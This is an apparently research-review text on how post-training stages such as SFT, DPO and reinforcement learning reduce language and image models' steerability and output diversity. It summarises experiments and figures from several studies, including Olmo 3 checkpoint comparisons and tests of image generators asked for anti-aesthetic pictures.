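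The RLHF runs used weaker penalties, from $\beta = 0.2$ down to $\beta = 0.001$. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell during training at every setting, and faster when $\beta$ was smaller. The default moved more gradually than under DPO, from 52% for the trained pole at $\beta = 0.2$ to 92% at $\beta = 0.001$.

Dierking and colleagues also flipped some of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a quarter of the labels flipped, leaving a three-to-one majority, the default at $\beta = 0.001$ was about as one-sided as with unanimous labels (93% against 92%), which fits the exponential amplification described earlier. With 45% flipped, the figure was 70%, because the reward models had learned only tiny gaps between the two answers and often scored the minority's choice higher.

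In free-form answers, however, steerability under RLHF depended on how long the model had trained, and a stronger penalty did not protect it. All the runs started at 6.28 and ended between 4.30 and 5.50. Runs with fairly strong penalties scored lowest, at 4.31 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 4.56 for $\beta = 0.05$, while the run with the weakest penalty ended at 5.38.

The way they computed the penalty may explain this. They rescaled the probabilities of the two answer options to add up to one and applied both the reward and the KL penalty to that pair, instead of sampling whole answers. This penalty limits how far the balance between the two options can shift, but it doesn't limit changes to anything else the model might write. The models did change elsewhere, and at $\beta = 0.1$ they put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters in the test after training, compared with more than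 90% before. An ordinary RLHF run, which penalizes changes to whole sampled answers, might protect free-form steering better.

Those low probabilities also weaken the multiple-choice results for RLHF, since the test compares the two letters even when the model would rarely answer with either. The SFT result is more reliable because in six of the twelve Llama runs, the finished model still put at least 80% of its probability on the letters, and steerability in those runs was at most 0.9%.

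### Can't or won't?

When a model doesn't follow a request, it may be unable to identify the answer the request calls for, or it may be able to identify that answer but not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. The recognition test separates them because its prompt differs from the steering prompt only in the task. A model that recognizes which answer fits each pole but doesn't choose it when told to has a "won't" failure, while one that fails both tasks has a "can't" failure.

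Most of the failures occurred because the models couldn't recognize the right answer. Recognition and steerability declined at similar rates during training, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed. On a smaller group of questions, the models recognized the right answer but still didn't follow the instruction.

To test whether restoring recognition would restore steering, the researchers further trained the final Llama-3.1 models from the SFT runs on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates and finished at 95%. The models still chose the trained pole 90% of the time by default. Free-form steering ended above its starting level. These results show that one-sided training had not permanently removed the opposing view, and that a developer can keep a strong default while still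 giving users access to the alternative.

The recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so practice on one could help directly with the other. The repair therefore does not prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The repair was also uneven. In one of the twelve runs the trained default fell to 35%, and in another only 21% of the free-form answers were usable at the end.

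A second experiment with real survey questions gives another reason to doubt that steering depends mainly on recognition. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 to answer political questions the way most very liberal Democrats or most very conservative Republicans do. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%.

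*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related decline in models' ability to judge who wrote a text. When base models and their post-trained versions were given the same plain prompt, the post-trained versions' answers distinguished the kinds of author less well in 14 of 18 comparisons. In the three model families with public checkpoints from each stage, the decline was usually complete after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the preference stages added little. Judging authorship is a different skill from recognizing a value, but the timing agrees with Dierking and colleagues' finding that SFT is enough to cause the damage.

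These experiments show what one-sided training can do, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim that the results describe deployed models. Developers usually train on many objectives at once, and their data would seldom favor a single answer to every question about a value. Each setting was also run only once, so the size of chance variation is unknown. Not all the starting models were strictly base models, since GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training.

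### What happens in released models

Sorensen and colleagues studied ordinary post-training by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In a typical task the prompt describes a person, lists several of that person's survey answers and asks for the next one. The model has to use this information to override its default predictions, which is a subtler form of steering than following a stated instruction. They tried several prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best result.

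Tuning made accuracy significantly worse in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly better in 7. Most of the others showed no significant change. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what chat training teaches. Eight tests of general ability also put examples in the prompt, but each question had one right answer. Tuning improved accuracy in 8 of the 24 comparisons on these tests and reduced it in 2, so the tuned models had evidently kept the general ability to learn from a prompt.

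Many of the losses are small in absolute terms. When predicting one person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, the three models lost 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points and stayed at about 40% accuracy. On a task about guessing number rules, the tuned versions did slightly better. These losses are much smaller than those in Dierking and colleagues' experiments, where control failed almost completely.

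Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may make some answers so likely that a few examples can't overturn them. An experiment in Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) is consistent with this. An instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model was told not to use a certain word. It still used the word in 5% of samples if the word had been an unlikely answer before the instruction, and in 44% if it had been a very likely one. The experiment did not include a base model, so it can't show that tuning creates the problem.

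Spectrum Suite can't identify what caused its 35 losses either. The released versions differ from their base models by everything the developer did after pretraining, which may include SFT, preference optimization, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and safety training. The losses are therefore evidence about whole post-training recipes, and preference optimization may have caused many of them or very few.

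#### Imitating groups of people

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found that a tuned model can also respond to a request too strongly. They asked three pairs of base and post-trained models to answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey in the role of, say, a Republican or a Protestant, and compared the spread of answers with that of the real respondents. Differences between groups were about 70% of their true size in the base models and roughly double their true size in the post-trained models. Someone using the post-trained models to study public opinion would see a much more divided country than the survey found.

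The same post-trained models usually did better than their base models when asked to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 pair, the gap between predicted and actual percentages (measured by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap) fell from 0.223 in the base model to 0.185 in the tuned one. When the models played individual respondents, the gap rose from 0.274 in the base model to 0.427 in the tuned one. The tuned models could report the group's opinions with some accuracy but failed to reproduce them when playing its members. That looks more like a "won't" than a "can't" in Dierking and colleagues' sense, or perhaps like a third kind of failure, since the models attempted the role but produced a caricature.

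The base models were not good at the task in absolute terms. Assuming that every answer is equally popular gives an error of 0.271, about the same as the error of the base version of Olmo. The base models clearly beat that assumption only on a measure that penalizes near misses on an ordered scale less than distant ones. The prompts also differed, with the base models continuing an interview transcript and the tuned models instructed to play a participant.

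#### Characters and authors

Role-play puts similar demands on a model. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and used another language model to mark down anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the second and third levels, so the models had trouble once a character became selfish or manipulative, even without outright malice. They tended to replace scheming with plain aggression.

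Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models, and villains may simply be harder to play. Villains made up 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset, and those in the test combined many negative traits with neutral ones such as ambition. Running the same test on base models, or on checkpoints from before and after safety training, would help show whether safety training is the cause.

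The evidence on writing style is similar. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the stylistic range of human writing, while for some texts an instruction-tuned model produced outputs whose style scores were almost identical. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reports that showing a model a few samples of an author's work did not convey the style. The outputs were less like the author's writing than a reference that conveyed only the content. The paper suggests, but did not test, that instruction-following pulls the writing toward a generic register. Training directly on the author's texts worked best for style but reduced quality somewhat.

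### Side effects of training for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code often follows preference optimization and can also change how well a model follows instructions. Studies of released models can easily confuse the effects of the two stages.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote 420 mathematics problems with extra instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, the best obeyed every instruction on only about half of the problems. They also trained four smaller models to see which training step reduces compliance. An untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model obeyed every instruction on 67 problems. That fell to 33 after SFT on long worked solutions from a stronger model, and to 32 after further reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone,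 it fell to 44, so SFT reduced compliance more than reinforcement learning did for this model. The other three models started at around 40 problems and lost at most nine, too few to support much of a conclusion.

Long reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, just before the answer. The share of problems on which the model fully complied rose from 44% to 59%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70% to 64%.

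Average compliance can also rise while the model stops complying with some requests. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and then tested it on IFEval, a set of instructions whose completion a program can check. The average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 sampled answers fell by 9.8 points. The same thing happened with a second model and on a second test.

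Before training, the model succeeded on many prompts some of the time. After training, it either always succeeded or always failed on more prompts. A user who asks once is better off on average, but asking again no longer helps with requests that used to succeed occasionally and now always fail. Wei and colleagues found that training changed the model's probabilities most at the first word or so of the answer, mostly by reordering openings that were already likely under the base model. The lost answers may therefore depend on openings that the model now rarely produces. They ran each training setup only once, so the exact numbers could shift.

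### Rewarding the request itself

All of these losses came from training that did not reward the model for doing what the prompt asked. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding the model for this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. The model had to rewrite a text to make it, for example, harder to read or less formal. Simple formulas score each such attribute from 0 to 1, so every text has a position in a space with one axis per attribute. Let $z_0$ be the position of the original text, $z^*$ the position the user wants, and $\hat z$ the position of the model's rewrite.

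Chang and colleagues use three measures, and lower is better for each. Steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the goal, $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$. The other two split this error into parts. Miscalibration is the part along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change, so it shows whether the model changed the text too much or too little. (It has nothing to do with a model's confidence in its answers.) Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the part at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the change the model made.

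Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, since the model fell short by a quarter of the requested change. Orthogonality is $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.71$, since the unwanted change in formality was as large as the change in difficulty. This rewrite would score fairly well if only reading difficulty were measured.

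This kind of side effect was common in the released models tested. Llama 3.3 70B made texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read, and it had more trouble making texts harder but less formal than making them both harder and more formal. Sampling many answers and keeping the best one helped, which means the models could produce better rewrites but seldom did.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and used steering error as the penalty. To see which part of the reward mattered, they also trained versions on miscalibration alone and on orthogonality alone. The averages come from 1,024 requests about texts the model had not seen in training.

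| What the reward measured | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training with the full reward cut steering error from 0.300 to 0.119. The original model reached only 0.210 even when Chang and colleagues sampled 128 answers and kept the best. Nearly all of the improvement from training was in miscalibration. A model that returns the text unchanged has a miscalibration of 1, so the original model's score of 0.986 means that it was, on average, about as far off as if it had done nothing. It returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, while the trained model never did.

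Side effects did not improve, with orthogonality at 0.147 before training and 0.160 after. This comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because copying a text produces no side effects, but a further test also showed little progress. Before training, requests to move the two attributes in opposite directions caused more side effects than requests to move them in the same direction. After training, the difference was almost gone. Chang and colleagues interpret this as better independent control, but their averages show that the difference shrank mainly because side effects rose for same-direction requests, from 0.216 to 0.322. They barely changed for opposite-direction requests, from 0.330 to 0.317.

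The two partial rewards show how closely the model follows what the reward measures. Rewarding only the requested change more than doubled the side effects. A reward for avoiding side effects alone nearly eliminated them, but it made the model much worse at making the requested change. The previous section's formula predicts this kind of result, because training favors whatever scores higher and does not preserve anything the reward leaves out.

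Reinforcement learning therefore does not reduce steerability by itself. Its effect depends on whether the reward varies with the request and covers everything the user wants to control. This is only partial evidence about reward fine-tuning, because Chang and colleagues scored the texts with formulas rather than human preferences. A reward model trained on human preferences also responds to general appeal, and it may not detect that a rewrite is slightly too formal. They tested one small model and two easily measured attributes, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a political viewpoint or an author's voice.

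Work on instruction-following supports the same conclusion. *VerIF* (2025) rewarded models for following instructions in single English prompts. The models also became better at following instructions in other languages, longer conversations and system prompts, without getting worse at mathematics. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) used a reward derived from reasoning models' own internal signals to improve their instruction-following without reducing their reasoning performance.

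In role-play, *Character-R1* (2026) rewarded models for drawing on the right facts about their characters, and its models stayed in character better than the alternatives on most measures. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) used a reward designed partly to stop overlong and repetitive replies. Reinforcement learning made the replies more varied and better written but left the models about as consistent in their roles as before.

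## Which stage of training removes the variety?

Measurements taken between training stages only partly support the common view among researchers that preference optimization makes chat models' answers so similar. Preference optimization can remove a lot of variety, but in the best-documented model family, SFT on a narrow set of examples had already removed most of it.

### The early case against RLHF

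Much of the early evidence came from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), in which Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. One measure of variety counted distinct word sequences. A second compared meanings, using a network that gives similar texts similar lists of numbers. A third used a classifier to check how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another. The RLHF model scored much lower than the SFT model on the first two measures and about the same on the third.

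They also took one summary of each post and measured how much the summaries differed from one another. RLHF reduced this variety only slightly. Choosing the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model did not reduce it on the first two measures, so the loss seems to come from the training itself and not just from which summaries the reward model scores highly.

This experiment isolates RLHF well because the two models differ only in that stage. But the comparison starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. In initial tests on general instruction-following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the models, and they suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. Stronger KL penalties, with $\beta$ as high as 1, gave less varied summaries, although the exact solution predicts the opposite.

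### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures output diversity in the base model as well as after later stages of training. It covers 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly and were trained on data from a broader mix of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

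Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks included summarization, mathematics, code, story writing and contested questions of value. Karouzos and colleagues scored only the final answers, not the reasoning text. They used the same three kinds of measure as Kirk and colleagues, plus the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. With 16 answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all the same to 16 if they have nothing in common.

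The table shows how much each stage changed the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

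In the Think line, SFT accounts for nearly all of the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since a model that imitates only two teachers learns a narrow range of answers. Sampling temperature doesn't explain the drop. They sampled every model at 0.6, and the base model was only 11% less varied at that temperature than at its recommended 1.0.

The answer depends heavily on how diversity is measured. When the Think models wrote stories, the score for distinct wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished one, while the score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An earlier experiment, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), also found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect different kinds of diversity, depending on whether diversity is measured in the model's next-token predictions or its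 finished outputs.

#### Why the Instruct figures need care

SFT for the Instruct models started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. This second round of SFT raised average variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. The −38 in the table is therefore the net change from the base model, not the effect of the second round alone. The next table shows the change at each stage of the Instruct models' training, in order, calculated from the scores for each task.

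| Task | After Think SFT | After Instruct SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | 38% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 30% | 80% | 27% | 26% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 34% | 93% | 45% | 33% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 61% | 82% | 45% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 44% | 51% | 42% | 37% |
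| Contested values (PRISM) | 25% | 35% | 24% | 22% |

On average, DPO removed about 37% of the variety the Instruct model had before DPO, almost exactly the amount that the second round of SFT had restored. In the Think line, DPO removed about 11%. The effect differed greatly between tasks. DPO removed most of the variety in news summaries but increased it in mathematics, where reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added. For stories and contested values, where users may have most reason to want variety, the largest loss came in the first round of SFT.

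Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed less variety in the Think line because little was left to remove. That is plausible, but the two lines also used different preference pairs. The Instruct set was larger and added longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Applying the same pairs to both SFT checkpoints would show how much of the difference comes from the starting point, but nobody has done this. Because language models wrote or judged much of this preference data, the result is better evidence about DPO as developers now use it than about human taste.

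#### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this may not mean that reinforcement learning is harmless. Some of the variety probably survived because the training had little effect on the tasks tested. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. The RL-Zero models' stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons.

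The kind of reward also affected how much variety remained. The model trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the one trained on code kept 88%. None of these runs used a KL penalty, and they all rewarded measurable success instead of a preference score, so they can't show how RLHF would affect the same base model.

#### Does writing out the reasoning cause the sameness?

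Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. They made the models skip the reasoning. On most tasks the answers became less accurate but stayed about as similar, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of answers the models give even without reasoning.

They conclude that skipping the reasoning recovers no variety, but their summarization scores contradict this. When the finished Think model skipped its reasoning, variety in its summaries of Reddit posts doubled, from 0.161 to 0.323, and variety rose for both sets of news summaries. The summaries also got much worse. Their win rate against reference summaries fell from 38% to 13% on the Reddit posts, so some of the added variety may just be a wider range of bad summaries.

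### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives?

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and few users would object to that. To distinguish this from a real loss of alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured variety among all 16 answers, then among the correct ones only. If training had only removed errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

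On IFEval, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the answers that followed the instructions. This makes sense, because a model can obey an instruction such as a word limit in many ways. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was below 10%, so most of the lost variety came from programs that didn't work. For mathematics, it was 57 to 64%.

For MBPP, another set of programming problems, it is uncertain how much of the lost variety was among correct programs. Karouzos and colleagues give 38%, but their published average scores imply 62 to 65%. In the Think line, for example, variety fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all programs and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. The second drop (0.132) is 65% of the first (0.202). If 38% is right, the loss on MBPP was mostly removed errors, but if the higher figure is right, it was mostly lost alternatives.

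The method has a weakness on all six tasks because the second measurement counts only problems that the model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model solves fewer problems, so its score may come from a different and probably easier set.

Stories have no correct answer, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare them in pairs. The finished Think and Instruct models each won over 97% of comparisons with the base model. Yet the effective number of different stories in a set of 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge saw only one story from each model at a time, so its choices could not reflect how similar a model's stories were to each other. A tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants one good story, but may not be for someone who wants a dozen different ideas.

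### The same question on other models

Random choices offer a simpler test of variety, because the right amount of variety is known in advance. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that the collapse described earlier (the same option in over 94% of calls) also occurs when the odds are uneven. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

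A second test, with opinion polls, is more informative because repeating percentages from the prompt is easy. On 100 survey questions, GPT-4o either answered as 100 different people or estimated the whole distribution of public opinion in one reply. The error, measured by total variation distance, was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the single estimate. GPT-4o therefore described the spread of opinion more accurately than it reproduced it in individual answers, much as Grief-Albert and colleagues found.

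The paper also tested each stage of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on random choices with known probabilities. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO raised the error by similar amounts, unlike in either line of Olmo 3. A model can also get much worse at this without RLHF, since the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a version of Mistral 7B that, according to public descriptions, had SFT but no RLHF. Further training doesn't have to cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 that continued pretraining on trillions of tokens, mostly for coding, did slightly better than its base model. However, all three base models that the paper compared with their tuned versions failed on the two uneven five-option targets.

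#### SFT can also restore variety

SFT trains a model to match its examples, so it should preserve variety if the examples are varied and numerous enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes this precise with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If $p$ is the distribution of answers in the target population and $q$ is the model's, then

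$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2, \qquad |C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

The KL divergence on the right is the part of the SFT loss that a better model could still remove. As it approaches zero, the model's collision probability must approach the population's. The bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1 between the two probabilities, but it rules out a model that fits varied data almost perfectly yet always gives the same answer.

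The paper tested this by fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen, on real people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, for three of the models, two answers from the same model were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as answers from two people. After about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Training on a small amount of data could raise the ratio first. The smallest Qwen model started with a ratio close to 1, but it rose to 2.2 on one survey before it fell again.

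On programming problems, by contrast, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones, before the extra fine-tuning. In a simulation, small networks trained from scratch on too little data from an artificial language produced outputs more varied than the language itself. Whether outputs are too varied or not varied enough depends on the model and the data, so the claim that tuned models lack variety is too broad even for SFT.

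A model can match the amount of variety in a population's answers and still get their proportions wrong. If the population splits 70/30 and the model splits 30/70, both have a collision probability of 0.58, even though the majority and minority are reversed.

### How much is due to preference optimization?

Preference optimization itself reduces variety. Kirk and colleagues' comparison shows this most directly, and the drops at DPO in OLMo 2 and the Olmo 3 Instruct line are consistent with it. The exponential amplification described earlier is a reason to expect this effect. But a comparison between a base model and a finished chat model can't show that preference optimization caused the whole loss, because SFT alone can produce a loss of the same size.

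The order of training makes it hard to assign each stage a fixed share of the lost variety. SFT comes first, so it has the most variety to remove, and a later stage can seem to remove little only because less was left. A fairer test would apply the same preference pairs to several starting points, including the base model and SFT checkpoints trained on narrow and broad data. It would also repeat each run, since the Olmo results come from one training run per checkpoint.

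A model can lose variety and still become easier to steer, as one of the Olmo 3 results shows. On IFEval, the finished Instruct model had 44% of the base model's variety, but the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction rose from 45% to 82%. The share with at least one success in 16 attempts also rose, from 74% to 89%. Some of the training data overlapped with the test, which may have raised the scores. Instructions about format are also easier to follow than requests for an unusual voice or an unpopular opinion, and these experiments did not test whether the stories and viewpoints that had become rare would return if a user asked for them.

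## Do image models still produce unusual styles on request?

Some image models mostly stop producing unattractive pictures when asked, after developers tune them on a general aesthetic score. In the most direct test so far, the worst affected model succeeded on only about a third of such requests, while a model tuned to follow prompts did about as well as its starting model. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than tuning itself. The evidence is much stronger for requests such as blur, gloom or an angry face than for named art styles.

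### Asking for pictures that most people would dislike

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators will break ordinary standards of beauty when a prompt explicitly asks them to. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they drew two to four of twelve visual dimensions, such as lighting, color and detail, and had a large Qwen model rewrite the caption to ask for a poor result on each. They took the descriptions of poor results from the labeling guidelines of VisionReward, a preference dataset in which people rate pictures on each dimension separately. A caption about a pizza might become a request for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of a pizza. They call the rewritten captions anti-aesthetic prompts.

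Every generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the anti-aesthetic prompt. The large Qwen model then judged which picture better fit the anti-aesthetic prompt. The generator succeeded if the judge chose the second picture, even by a small margin. This is a low bar, because the plain caption never mentioned the unusual traits.

Two other scores measure how far the pictures changed. HPSv3, a reward model trained on human comparisons, scored both pictures against the plain caption on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. A large drop means that the second picture is much further from what people usually like. A smaller Qwen model, which Guo and colleagues trained on VisionReward's ratings, scored only the traits that the prompt was meant to worsen, so a larger drop in this score means closer compliance.

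The ten generators came from four families:

- Flux Dev is a widely used open model that, according to Guo and colleagues, was probably already tuned for looks. DanceFlux is Flux Dev after reinforcement learning on two rewards, the preference score HPSv2.1 (an older relative of HPSv3) and a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the text. PrefFlux is a second tuned version, and Flux Krea starts from an earlier, less processed checkpoint.
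- SDXL is an older open model, which they compared with Playground v2.5, a variant tuned heavily for aesthetics.
- Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5M) appears in its original form and in two versions tuned with Flow-GRPO, one on GenEval, for following prompts, and one on PickScore, another preference score.
- Nano Banana is a closed model from Google.

In the table, the scores for plain captions come from adding the published drop back to the published score for anti-aesthetic prompts.

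| Model | HPSv3, plain caption | HPSv3, anti-aesthetic prompt | Change in requested traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | −1.09 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | −0.67 |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | −1.03 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | −1.30 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | −1.14 |
| Playground v2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | −1.20 |
| SD3.5M | 11.7 | 6.5 | −1.31 |
| SD3.5M, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | −1.26 |
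| SD3.5M, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | −1.12 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | −3.26 |

DanceFlux's pictures changed least in response to the anti-aesthetic prompts. On about 64% of prompts, the picture it made from the anti-aesthetic prompt fit that prompt no better than the one it made from the plain caption. Its success rate was significantly lower than Flux Dev's ($p < 10^{-10}$). DanceFlux differs from Flux Dev only by the extra reinforcement learning, so this is the study's clearest evidence that reward fine-tuning can make a model fail to follow requests for unusual styles.

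The results for the other two aesthetic variants are more mixed. Playground's success rate was also significantly lower than SDXL's, but its HPSv3 scores dropped slightly more from ordinary to anti-aesthetic pictures. Its ordinary pictures scored 2.8 points above SDXL's, and its anti-aesthetic pictures scored 2.7 points above. Guo and colleagues' significance test on HPSv3 compares only the anti-aesthetic pictures, so for this pair it mostly reflects that Playground makes prettier pictures in general.

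Tuning SD3.5M on PickScore did not significantly lower its success rate (p = 0.57). The tuned model moved toward the requested style about as often as the original, but not as far. It scored higher than the original on HPSv3 by 1.7 points for plain captions and 4.1 points for anti-aesthetic prompts. A user who asked for a grim, badly lit street would probably get a somewhat grimmer street than usual, but the image would still be fairly attractive.

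Language models from the Qwen family wrote the prompts, chose the better picture and scored the traits, so they could share blind spots. Guo and colleagues checked the choices against human ratings and found strong agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and GPT-5 made the same choice in 85% of pairs. Errors in judging are therefore unlikely to explain DanceFlux's result, though they could easily hide or create small differences such as those between SD3.5M and its GenEval version. Each image model also made only one picture per prompt, so the study didn't test whether a user who tried again would get the requested look.

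### Angry, frightened and sad faces

In a second test, Guo and colleagues wrote 30 emotionally neutral prompts, each with a gap that they filled with happiness, sadness, fear or anger. They cropped each picture to the face and used BLIP, a model that scores how well a text describes a picture, to measure how clearly the face showed the emotion. They left out SDXL, which often failed to draw a person facing the camera, and added Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as a model without strong aesthetic tuning.

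| Model | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Flux Dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| PrefFlux | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Flux Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Nano Banana | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DanceFlux scored lowest on all three negative emotions but near the top on happiness, so it had not become worse at drawing expressions in general. When the prompt mentioned a negative emotion only once, DanceFlux usually drew a neutral or even cheerful face. Scores can be compared within a column but not across a row, because BLIP gave even the best happy faces only about 0.6. With 30 prompts per emotion, the smaller gaps, such as 0.50 against 0.45 for fear, may be due to chance.

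On the poster for the same work, Guo and colleagues extend the comparison to 100 prompts for pictures that criticize war, pollution, censorship or inequality. They report that DanceFlux turned the criticism into something polished, while Flux Krea preserved it. They cite higher HPSv3 scores for DanceFlux's pictures, which confirm the polish but don't measure whether the pictures still conveyed the criticism.

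### How reward models rank the requested picture

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the reward models themselves favor the conventional picture. They gave each model the anti-aesthetic prompt and both pictures from a pair, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that the large Qwen judge had chosen. They included BLIP-L and CLIP-L, which match images to text and have had no preference training.

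| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Chose the picture that fit the request |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | no | 97% |
| CLIP-L | no | 91% |
| PickScore | yes | 85% |
| HPS (first version) | yes | 84% |
| ImageReward | yes | 76% |
| MPS | yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38% |

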